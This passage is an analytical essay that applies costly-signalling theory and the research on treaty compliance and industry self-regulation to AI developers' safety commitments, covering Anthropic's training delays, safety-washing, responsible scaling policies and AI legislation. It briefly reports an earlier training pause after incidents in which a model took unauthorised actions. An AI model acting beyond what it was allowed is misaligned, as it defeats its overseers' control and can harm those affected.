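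A signal's meaning also depends on who else is sending it, a point that *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) takes from evolutionary game theory. In September 2023, publishing a framework distinguished Anthropic from other developers. Now that most leading developers have one and California law requires it, having a framework is weak evidence of what a company believes, and refusing to write one would draw more attention.

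### Four ways to pay

James Fearon applied Spence's idea to war in 1997, asking how a country can show that its threat is not a bluff. It can sink costs, by spending money it will never get back, or tie its hands, by arranging to suffer later if it backs down. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these differ both in when the sender bears the costs and in whether the costs depend on what it does next. Sunk costs are immediate and fall on the sender whatever happens, while tied-hands costs come later and only if it breaks its word. Recombining the two properties gives two more mechanisms, installment costs and reducible costs.

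*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping the promise | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | At once | None: the money is gone | Building facilities to test models |
| Installment costs | Later, often in a stream | None: the payments fall due anyway | Continuing verification of AI systems |
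| Tied hands | Later | The sender pays nothing | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Reducible costs | At once | The sender recovers some of the cost | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something if it backs down. Strictly, that definition covers only signals that tie the sender's hands. It leaves out sunk costs, such as the money a developer spends on building a testing facility, which is gone even if the developer keeps every promise it makes.

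Most real commitments combine these mechanisms. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad, where construction is a sunk cost and maintenance an installment cost. Anthropic has likewise already paid to develop its ASL-3 filters and pays to run them every day, but it could switch them off, so an outsider should discount the future payments. The Seoul pledge is a weak case of tied hands, since a company that breaks it suffers little more than embarrassment. Interpretability research is harder to judge as a signal. The spending pays off for a developer that keeps a promise to understand its models before releasing them, but it may also help a developer that only wants a better product.

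In December 2017, Quek tested how 1,707 American adults reacted to each mechanism. They read that Country X had threatened war over territory and had attached a cost of 0, 2 or 10 to the threat, on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. They then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat.

| Mechanism | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
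| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For the first three mechanisms, a threat with a low cost was no more convincing than a free one. Fearon had suspected this, reasoning that a half-hearted signal suggests the sender is unwilling to pay for a full one. A high cost made the threat more convincing, though for installment costs the increase over a free threat was small enough to be chance. Only reducible costs made the threat more believable at every step up in cost, possibly because readers could see that X would want to recover what it had spent.

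It is not safe to compare the rows with each other. A threat that costs nothing is the same under any mechanism, yet the scores in the first column range from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone must have caused that difference, which is larger than the effect of a high cost in three of the four experiments.

In an earlier set of games that Quek ran, players who had more reason to stand firm paid sunk costs more often, so the payment was informative. But their opponents were just as likely to give way when players did not pay.

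### The Claude that Anthropic held back

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic, then a start-up of roughly 50 people, finished training a chatbot more powerful than anything Dario Amodei had seen. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's profile for TIME, reports that Amodei knew releasing it could bring fame and fortune but held it back because he worried about the consequences. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

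CSET read the delay as a costly signal. Anthropic waited until another company had a similar product on the market, and so gave up revenue it could not recover. CSET classed this loss as an installment cost and said it made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. CSET thought OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document on the model's risks and safeguards, had done less to convince people.

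Amodei gave a similar account in a February 2026 interview, calling the decision not to release Claude before ChatGPT "very commercially expensive" (Tech Newsday, *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, 2026). Anthropic had worried that a release would start an arms race and leave too little time for safety work. NDTV, covering the same interview, described the cost as the loss of Anthropic's market lead.

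How much the delay shows about Anthropic's sincerity, though, depends on what the company expected to lose when it decided to wait. In the summer of 2022 no chatbot had yet drawn the audience that ChatGPT soon would, so Anthropic gave up only a chance of a fortune, which is worth much less than a certain one. It could also have had ordinary reasons to wait. Fifty people would have struggled to serve millions of users, and an early chatbot that gave offensive or dangerous answers could have damaged a young company. These reasons are conjecture, but outsiders can't tell the motive from the delay alone.

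Anthropic had little to gain from looking safe in 2022, when few customers or legislators were following chatbots, so an insincere company would have had little reason to make this sacrifice for show. The decision is therefore better evidence of sincerity than most of what developers have done since, when many more people have been watching.

It is poor evidence that holding a model back prevents a race, because the race started within months anyway. In the same TIME profile, Amodei compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The market rewards companies that take risks, and Amodei said, "I don't want us to be in this impossible prisoner's dilemma."

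Anthropic did something similar in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how the company published a 244-page system card and gave selected technology partners access to the model so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers had comparable tools. Outsiders had more evidence this time, because the partners could try the model and judge whether the stated reason for withholding it made sense.

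CSET's reading of the 2022 delay led to a dispute at OpenAI, where Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, sat on the board. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Sam Altman objected that the paper was too hard on OpenAI and too complimentary about Anthropic. In an email described by the New York Times and cited by Futurism, he told Toner that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it over a data breach. Toner defended the paper as academic work. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a New Yorker report that Altman then set board members against each other to try to remove Toner. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within five days.

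Toner's criticism appeared to go against her own interest, though it was less surprising from a safety researcher than it would have been from one of OpenAI's investors. Altman's reaction suggests that the reward in Spence's condition, here the benefit of looking safe, was already large by the autumn of 2023, because a think-tank report comparing two companies' caution could seem dangerous during a federal investigation.

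### Six weeks in the winter of 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. He said the delay was meant to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents this and other steps "as a demonstration of our belief" in a set of principles for AI legislation. The announcement is therefore an explicit attempt at a costly signal, and outsiders can apply Spence's test by asking whether the delay would have cost an insincere company more than a sincere one.

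Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from work on making models more capable to projects such as alignment. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones.

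All four kinds of cost are present. Amodei made the announcement in late November, so Anthropic may already have lost several weeks, a sunk cost. The remaining weeks and the 14-day waits are installments, which the company could still cancel. It has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January, but this ties its hands only slightly because it decides whether it is satisfied. The security work is a reducible cost, because a developer that means to protect its next model needs that work anyway and benefits from it by following through.

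How much Anthropic gave up by delaying depends on what would have happened otherwise. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would give up half its lead. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026), so six weeks now brings about as much progress as three months did then.

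But the delay applies only to an unreleased model. Anthropic kept selling its current models, and the announcement didn't prevent it from improving models it had already pretrained. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a commenter called Archimedes asked whether this was safety-washing. Perhaps the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks refining the results anyway. If so, an insincere developer would give up almost nothing by pausing.

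Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, defended the delay and pointed to the staff transfers and security work as further sacrifices, but also mentioned that OpenAI had lost about as much time to safety problems that autumn. If so, Anthropic hardly lost ground to its main rival, and the delay was a smaller sacrifice than its length suggests.

Anthropic had also paused some training earlier in the year, for several weeks, after two incidents that included unauthorised actions by one of its models. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed a pause of its own before that. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set security criteria before returning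 to its old job. Almost any company would repair its defences after such an incident, if only to keep its customers, so Anthropic's earlier pause shows little about what it believes. Amodei says that no incident prompted the winter delay. If that is right, the delay is better evidence than the pause, but it is also harder to check, because outsiders could see the incidents and can't see a training schedule.

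Somebody with access to Anthropic's internal plans could settle much of this by checking when pretraining was due to start and what the company's computers did instead. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, and METR has already reviewed its internal data and interviewed its staff. Employees know too, and the LessWrong commenter Jacob Young expected somebody to blow the whistle if the delay were a cover for racing ahead. Since 19 November Anthropic has also had public shareholders, who could sue over a false account of its product plans. An outright lie would therefore be risky, but Anthropic could quite safely make an accurate statement about a delay that sacrificed little, because there would be no deception to report.

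Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026), a Korean report on the day's trading, put the increase in the company's value at about $190 billion and offered more than one explanation. Some analysts credited the safety measures with raising trust in the company. Bargain hunters may also have been buying, since the shares had dipped below their offer price the week before. Technology shares rose generally. Reuters had also reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to resist quantum computers, which could have impressed investors.

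If even a tenth of the rise came from the delay, shareholders gained $19 billion from it, and a company with no interest in safety would wait six weeks for that. This gain would correspond to Spence's reward of 20. But Anthropic can't have counted on it, because investors might as easily have sold their shares in response to the delay. A test of sincerity has to use the reward Anthropic expected in advance, which nobody outside the company knows.

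Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice in ways outsiders can't easily see. A forced choice is not evidence of sincerity, so a count of Anthropic's sacrifices overstates the evidence unless it excludes the ones the company couldn't have avoided.

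### When recruits repay the cost

Amodei's theory of how Anthropic improves the industry, which he calls the Race to the Top, implies that a company regains part of what it sacrifices to behave well. Anthropic adopts some responsible practice, X, and people join the company because of it. Amodei asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always "become much more interested in X". Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

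Skilled AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a practice that attracts them is worth money. In the worked example, attracting recruits worth 6 would raise the reward from 10 to 16, enough to make an insincere developer pay the full cost of 15.

Whether gains in recruiting ruin the signal depends on when they arrive. Recruits who come because of an announcement benefit careless and careful developers alike, but recruits who would leave if the company dropped the practice give it a reason to keep its word. Their loyalty works like a reducible cost, the only kind that convinced Quek's readers even when it was small. Anthropic probably has employees of both kinds, and outsiders could learn something about the proportions by watching who resigns after the company weakens a policy.

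Recruits' stated reasons are themselves cheap talk. Mowshowitz points out that candidates for jobs at Anthropic need to fit its culture, so they may cite X because they think they are expected to, which leads rival companies to overestimate how much X matters to recruits.

The Race to the Top also makes later adoptions less informative about whether X works. A rival that copies X to stop losing engineers would do so whatever it thought about safety. This hardly matters if the aim is to make AI safer, since a good safeguard protects people regardless of why a company installed it.

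### Small costs now and a large prize later

Everything so far assumes that a developer's incentives and beliefs stay roughly as they are. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a case where they might change. It covers how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would never use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, and identifies two problems that AI makes worse.

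The power-shift problem is that a signal sent today reveals or changes only today's incentives. Powerful AI might free a country from most of the constraints it now faces, and sums that look enormous today could look trivial after an AI-driven economic boom. An aggressive government could behave with restraint, accept any losses from doing so, wait until it had an overwhelming advantage, and then break its promise. To deter this, the penalty would have to exceed everything the government could gain by breaking the promise.

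The type-shift problem is that a sender may change after sending a signal. Signalling models usually give each sender a fixed type, such as sincere or insincere. But governments replace their personnel and people change their minds, perhaps especially when great power comes within reach. A signal that was accurate when sent can therefore become misleading.

Patell and Guest focus on the American state because its armed forces would pose the threat to other countries, and because foreign governments may treat American companies as extensions of the state. They do not claim that their argument applies to a developer's safety promises, but part of it does. The two problems apply to those promises to different degrees.

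Suppose that being first to automate AI research is worth 100 to a developer, and that a reputation for caution keeps regulators away until then. A developer that planned to abandon its safeguards at that moment would gladly give up 15 now to keep that reputation. It would also give up six weeks, or make any other sacrifice that left it in the race. Afterimage came close to this argument in a LessWrong comment defending Anthropic. He or she doubted that Amodei would fake a pause, because the company would lose trust for very little gain, but made an exception for the last few months before superintelligence, which is when a safety promise would matter most.

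Power shift is nonetheless a milder problem for companies than for states. A dominant country would have nobody above it to enforce its promises, while a company answers to a government and depends on other firms for chips and electricity. Lawmakers can raise the penalty for breaking a rule as the gain from breaking it grows. That protection would fail only if a developer's AI made the developer strong enough to ignore the law, or if the government wanted the developer to go ahead. Patell and Guest also observe that restraint needs to be credible only until the strategic situation changes. Similarly, a voluntary delay may need to be credible only until legislators can replace it with a binding rule.

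A given sum of money already matters less to companies as they grow. A billion dollars was more than a 50-person start-up could have given up in 2022, but it is about 0.07% of the $1.42 trillion at which the market valued Anthropic on 30 November 2026. Sacrifices that sound impressive in dollars may therefore be weaker evidence of a company's sincerity each year.

The problem of type shift, where an actor's motives change after it makes a commitment, applies almost entirely to companies too, and may be worse for them. A state's constitution and large civil service slow such changes, while a company can replace its chief executive in an afternoon, as OpenAI briefly did. Anthropic has kept the same chief executive throughout, which helps. But it has grown from about 50 people to several thousand, it raised $81 billion from public investors in November, and in February it dropped its promise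 to pause. Its decision to hold back Claude is evidence of what its leaders believed in 2022, but weaker evidence about the company now, even if nobody there was ever insincere.

Patell and Guest's alternative to costly signals is a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that makes it very hard or impossible for the sender to break its promise. Such a guarantee doesn't depend on the sender's motives, so it would hold even if they changed. A developer could come close to one by giving an outside body control over something the developer needs for a large training run, such as part of the computing power. Embedded evaluators are a more modest step, because their access lets them notice a broken promise but not prevent it. The winter delay includes no such guarantee, and Anthropic can begin pretraining in January if it decides that its own safety work is good enough.

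## Safety-washing and the choice of proposals that bind least

Spence's condition concerns a single commitment and who can bear the burden of making it. But developers have many proposals to choose from, and researchers and governments keep writing more. A company can look careful without lying or breaking a promise by adopting the proposals that match what it was going to do anyway and ignoring the rest.

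### Towels and butterflies

Safety-washing means making a company or product look safer, or more concerned with safety, than it is. The term comes from "greenwashing", which Jay Westerveld coined to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse towels to help the environment while saving money on laundry. Oil companies later greenwashed on a larger scale. By one critical account, Chevron spent little on a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California but many millions on television advertisements about it.

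The towel cards probably save some water, and the preserve presumably helps the butterflies. Safety-washing can also do some good, but it misleads people by exaggerating how much. A developer might choose a convenient definition of "safety", so that work on keeping a chatbot polite counts as progress on preventing catastrophe. Or it might hire a safety team and promote the team to journalists, but give it no say over releases.

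Safety-washing doesn't have to be deliberate. Some of the hotel managers who put up the cards care about water. Likewise, an engineer may sincerely think that a more capable model is a safer one, and the marketing department may believe the engineer. Nobody has lied, but the public still ends up thinking the company is more cautious than it is.

Safety-washing is also hard to prove. Anyone can compare an oil company's advertisements with its carbon emissions, but experts have no agreed measure of how safe an AI developer is. A researcher who finds the arguments about human extinction weak, and works on making medical software more reliable instead, considers that safety work. Someone who calls it safety-washing is only restating their disagreement with the researcher about which risks matter.

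Sincere but weak adoption and honest failure can both look like safety-washing from outside. In a sincere but weak adoption, a company takes up a measure that does little, but thinks it worth having and describes it accurately. In an honest failure, a company tries something demanding, finds that it doesn't work and admits it. Anthropic's capability thresholds look more like an honest failure, since the company used them for over two years and then admitted how ambiguous they were. It would have been safety-washing to keep advertising the thresholds after finding this out.

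These distinctions matter a great deal for judging the company but much less for judging the proposal, because in all three cases a developer has adopted something that doesn't work.

### When adoption counts against a proposal

Suppose researchers have published 100 safety proposals and half of them would work. Suppose also that developers adopt every proposal that is easy for them to follow and refuse all the burdensome ones.

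| | Effective | Ineffective | Share effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, so adopted | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Costly, so refused | 40 | 10 | 80% |

Before anyone knows whether developers will adopt it, a given proposal has a 50% chance of working. An effective proposal has a 10 in 50 chance of adoption and an ineffective one has a 40 in 50 chance, so adoption is evidence against a proposal, with a likelihood ratio of a quarter. Adoption lowers the chance that the proposal works to 20%, and refusal raises it to 80%.

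This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by adopters choosing which proposals to accept. The figures are invented, but the imbalance they assume is plausible. Dealing with a dangerous model often means delaying it, turning away customers or letting outsiders inspect it, all of which cost money, while an ineffective measure can easily require none of these.

The effect disappears if proposals that are easy to adopt are as likely to work as hard ones. With 25 effective and 25 ineffective proposals in the easy group, half of the adopted ones work, as before. The effect reverses if the effective proposals tend to be the easy ones. That may be true of some technical safety work, since a model that reliably follows instructions is safer and easier to sell. If 40 of the 50 easy proposals worked, adoption would raise the estimated chance that a proposal works to 80%.

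Developers could also cancel the effect by considering whether a proposal works, and not only how easy it is to adopt, but they would have to give effectiveness a lot of weight. If they still adopted every easy proposal, they would also need to adopt 30 of the 40 hard ones that work. Effective proposals would then make up 40 of the 80 adopted, the same share as among all proposals. Alternatively, they could reject 30 of the 40 easy proposals that don't work, which would leave 10 that work and 10 that don't.

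In this example, adoption is a bad sign only because it shows that a proposal doesn't constrain developers. Someone who has already learned this by reading the proposal learns nothing more from its adoption, since such proposals have a 20% chance of working whether or not developers adopt them. The selection effect therefore matters most to people who hear about an adoption without reading the proposal, as nearly everyone does when the proposal is a forty-page safety policy.

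A measure with a 20% chance of working can still be worth adopting if it puts little burden on the developer. The example is a reason not to treat adoption as a recommendation, but it is not a reason to discourage developers from adopting such measures.

### Treaties that are easy to keep

Political scientists have debated the same problem in international law, where nobody can force states to sign treaties. By the 1990s, one school of researchers had found that states generally keep their treaties with hardly any enforcement. They concluded that enforcement mattered less than people had assumed, and that the occasional violation usually resulted from administrative confusion.

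Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied with a story in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* A school board member wants to know whether cutting music budgets does any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make about equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra that rarely rehearses can switch from Mahler to easier music, such as Haydn. She can't tell whether the cuts did harm by counting mistakes unless she allows for the difficulty of the music.

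States seldom spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore wanted to measure a treaty's "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They thought most treaties were shallow by this measure.

Their model explains why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. In it, two countries would each charge 100% tariffs without a treaty. Each can gain by cheating on an agreement to cut tariffs, and as the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even the threat of never cooperating again can't deter it if the cut is more than about 37%.

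The logic applies at least roughly to companies that sign safety pledges, but the numbers don't, because these companies aren't trading partners and can't retaliate in the same way. If bad publicity is the only penalty for breaking the Seoul pledge, companies can be expected to keep it only when doing so would hurt them less than the bad publicity.

Researchers later disputed whether signing a treaty changes anything. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, a country promises not to restrict the payments its residents make abroad for ordinary trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) returned to Simmons's data, which covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, and examined what the signatories had been doing before they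 signed.

The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they signed, and their behaviour in those years was already statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had signed. The Fund had encouraged this, since it usually urged members to remove their restrictions before signing. Von Stein compared the situation to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. She estimated that selection accounted for 31% to 95% of the apparent effect of signing, and concluded that the treaty did little to constrain anyone.

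Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, disagreed with von Stein on two grounds. First, her method reduced the estimated effect from 27 points to 13, but most of that drop came from choices unrelated to selection, such as how to handle the passage of time. When they reran her method without adjusting for selection, the estimate was already down to about 16. Second, they argued that her method was unsound, and their own comparison of similar countries gave results close to the original 27.

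Their other objection was that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. A government that expects to be embarrassed if it breaks a promise will sign only if it thinks it can comply, and will then try harder to comply than it would have without signing. It may also change its behaviour beforehand because it plans to sign, in which case part of the improvement before signing is an effect of the treaty.

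Google DeepMind published its safety framework on 17 May 2024, four days before it signed the Seoul pledge to have one. It may have signed because the pledge now required no extra work, or it may have hurried to finish the framework because the summit was coming. The dates fit both explanations, and in either case the signature adds little to what outsiders could already learn from the framework.

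Even on von Stein's reading, signing the treaty identified countries that meant to keep their payments unrestricted, which a bank deciding where to lend would want to know. But signing wasn't evidence that the treaty had made them do so.

### The chemical industry's promise

The best-studied case of companies regulating themselves is probably Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association set up in 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most of the public didn't distinguish one chemical company from another.

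The association required every member to adopt Responsible Care's more than 100 management practices, but the programme set no limits on pollution. A company had to work towards "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which it could in principle do by using less office paper. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies graded their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

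King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the government's register of toxic emissions to follow 3,606 facilities from about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of its size and type. Between 130 and 160 firms took part in Responsible Care, including most of the biggest.

Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, as were firms with well-known names, which had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. This last result is shaky. It stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, a method that estimates the effect of membership only from the few companies that joined or left during the study. Members may also have reported their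 emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier. It is safer to conclude only that King and Lenox found no sign that joining made a company clean up faster.

The industry as a whole nearly halved its toxic emissions in those years. Anyone who looked only at the members would have seen them adopt a code and then pollute less, and might have credited the code.

Two later studies tried to correct for firms choosing for themselves whether to join. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that the programme raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same economists, found that the programme cut accidents by 69.3%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. A second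 method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants.

One possible explanation is that companies carried out the parts of the Responsible Care code that paid for themselves and neglected the others, since an explosion wrecks a company's own plant while the neighbours breathe most of the pollution. If AI developers behave the same way, their frameworks should work better against accidents that would ruin the product than against harms to outsiders. This is conjecture, but Responsible Care does not prove that voluntary codes are useless.

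In 2005, the programme made independent certification compulsory for all participants, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists outside pressure and impartial checks among the features that successful programmes share. King and Lenox had earlier pointed to the nuclear power industry, where self-regulation seemed to work partly because a government regulator backed it and could shut a plant down.

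Much of this evidence concerns which actors join a given scheme. In AI, the selection effect is mainly about which schemes actors choose, so the treaty argument of Downs and colleagues is a closer match. The chemical case still shows how much data an outsider needs to check a scheme. King and Lenox had ten years of public emissions data for a heavily measured industry, while nobody publishes a register of near-catastrophes at AI companies.

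### The 2023 dispute over responsible scaling

Within weeks of Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy (RSP), people worried about AI were arguing over whether developers liked RSPs for the wrong reason. Some people in the argument wanted to pause development of more powerful models, whereas an RSP let developers continue until their own tests gave bad results.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, defended responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). Anyone who wants a pause presumably has a condition in mind for ending it, he argued, so they should ask developers to write it into an RSP. He considered calls for a pause too vague to act on. He also argued that governments find it easy to regulate an industry once most of it has accepted a standard and a few companies are going ahead without it.

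Hubinger also listed as an advantage that the strictest conditions would apply only to future models, because companies and governments give up "potential future value" much more readily than money they are already making. Hubinger describes this selection effect approvingly, since supporters hoped to hold developers to the expensive conditions once they applied.

Akash Wasil replied that the actual policies fell well short of the ideal. A good policy would name the tests, the scores that would stop development and the safeguards that would allow it to restart. Wasil paraphrased the existing ones as closer to "please trust us to figure it out later". Anthropic had left its plans for the more dangerous levels mostly unwritten. Wasil's main complaint was that the publicity might lead policymakers to think the problem was under control. Supporters also kept calling stronger measures unrealistic,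 and those measures became less realistic as respected groups repeated the claim.

Other critics compared RSPs with nuclear reactor regulation, where the designer has to show that the chance of core damage is below a stated figure. RSPs contained no such figure. They specified what a model must not be able to do without safeguards, but did not estimate how much danger remained below that line. Several people also disliked the name. One commenter compared it to "responsible fishing policy", which implies that the fishing will continue.

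The defenders of responsible scaling policies (RSPs) conceded much of this. METR had written that it expected voluntary commitments to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI". Paul Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that a very good RSP might cut the risk tenfold, but that people could reasonably object to private companies running a 1% risk of extinction and calling it responsible. The case for RSPs was that they would make effective regulation more likely. If they made regulation harder, Christiano would have had "significant reservations".

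Holden Karnofsky disclosed in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that he was married to Anthropic's president and so had a financial interest in the company. He would have preferred a worldwide pause if everyone had shared his view of the risks. Since they didn't, he valued responsible scaling policies (RSPs) for their broad appeal. He expected lawmakers to treat the industry's standard as a minimum if voters wanted strict rules, and he thought one that included conditions for pausing would be much better than nothing if they didn't.

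In *What's up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?*, a dialogue with Ryan Greenblatt from the same autumn, Oliver Habryka distinguished a document that predicts what a company will do from one that binds it. He argued that companies will avoid writing anything that matters if they believe they can never take it back, and he thought this was why Anthropic's policy had left the most important decisions for later. Greenblatt thought it was mostly good for a company to face consequences for weakening its policy, and suggested that it could mark some passages as firm and others as its current best guess.

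Habryka's point is a version of the trade-off between depth and enforcement. The more strictly a developer expects to be held to a promise, the less it will promise. When the developer also writes the terms, firmness can therefore be a misleading sign of quality, because a document full of "shall" may require little that the company would have objected to doing.

Legislators in California later turned frameworks into a legal duty, as the defenders had hoped. As the critics had feared, Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause, which had never stopped it from training a model. But both sides thought developers had accepted RSPs because they required little at first. The defenders' argument depended on what would happen afterwards, so developers' adoption of RSPs was never good evidence for it.

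### What developers have said about actual rules

If developers choose the proposals that bind them least, their support should fall as rules get stricter. Their positions on recent laws and codes are a rough test of this.

| Measure | Main demands on the largest developers | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 (vetoed) | A safety plan, a way to shut a model down, yearly outside audits, state lawsuits over serious harm | Against: OpenAI, Google, Meta. Mildly favourable once amended: Anthropic. For: Elon Musk, who owned xAI |
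| SB 53, California, 2025 (law) | Publish a framework and follow it, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | For: Anthropic. Sought changes, then welcomed the result: OpenAI. Called it a positive step once signed: Meta |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 (voluntary) | Chapters on safety and security, transparency and copyright | Signed in full: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral. Safety chapter only: xAI. Refused: Meta |
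| Anthropic's draft bill, US Congress, 2026 | A power to block models, which the government could use only by persuading a court | Anthropic circulated it |

The two California bills, both by state senator Scott Wiener, fit the prediction. SB 1047 would have required audits and exposed developers to lawsuits if their models caused a disaster, and three of the largest developers opposed it. SB 53 left those parts out, and most of the opposition from individual developers softened, although industry associations still lobbied against it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed and observed that leading developers already did much of what it required. By Downs and colleagues' definition, SB 53 is therefore a shallow law for Anthropic, though perhaps a deeper one for a company with no safety framework.

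In July 2024 Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, including limits on the state's power to punish a company before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of them in August. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but didn't endorse it. OpenAI came out against the amended bill the same week, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Weakening the bill moved Anthropic toward support but left OpenAI opposed, so the developers' positions can't have depended only on how strict the bill was.

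The European code fits less well with the prediction that companies choose the proposals that bind them least. OpenAI and Google both signed it, although its safety chapter is more demanding than SB 53 in several respects and in many cases calls for outside evaluators to examine a model. But the code is a way of showing compliance with the EU's AI Act, which binds developers whether they sign or not. A company that refuses has to show compliance another way and can probably expect closer attention from regulators. Signing may therefore have been easier than refusing, even with the code's heavier obligations.

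xAI's choice is the oddest. It accepted the safety chapter and rejected the ones on transparency and copyright, having complained that parts of the code would harm innovation. A company that only wanted to avoid safety rules would have done the opposite. Together with Musk's support for SB 1047, this suggests that xAI minded safety obligations less than it minded disclosing its training methods or answering to copyright holders. That is compatible with the selection effect, since companies avoid what costs them most, and safety rules are not always the most expensive thing on offer.

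Meta refused the whole code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta had also released the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. Promising safeguards is much harder for a model that strangers can alter on their own computers, so the same rule can bind one developer far more tightly than another, which a ranking of laws by strictness doesn't show.

The draft bill is an extreme case of a company choosing its own terms, because Anthropic was promoting a law that would bind Anthropic. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026, after Anthropic had circulated it confidentially in Congress. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would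 also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

Yet SB 53 gives California no power to block a model, so on that point the draft was stricter than a law Anthropic had already endorsed. A developer can accept a new federal power and still end up less regulated overall if the same bill removes enough state rules. Outsiders need to weigh everything a bill would change before they can say whether a company gave anything up by supporting it.

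Support seems to fall as rules become more binding, but four measures and half a dozen companies are too few to establish the cause. The measures came at different times, and models became more capable between 2024 and 2026, which may have changed some minds. SB 1047 had drafting problems that worried people with no stake in an AI company. A developer might also sincerely think that light rules work better while the science is young, and would then support the same bills as one that only wanted to save money.

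A developer's response when legislators tighten a bill it already supports would be more informative than its initial support. If it withdraws, its support probably depended on how little the bill required. If it still backs the bill, that explanation fails, although the company may expect the tighter version to hurt its competitors more.

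## When being bound is profitable

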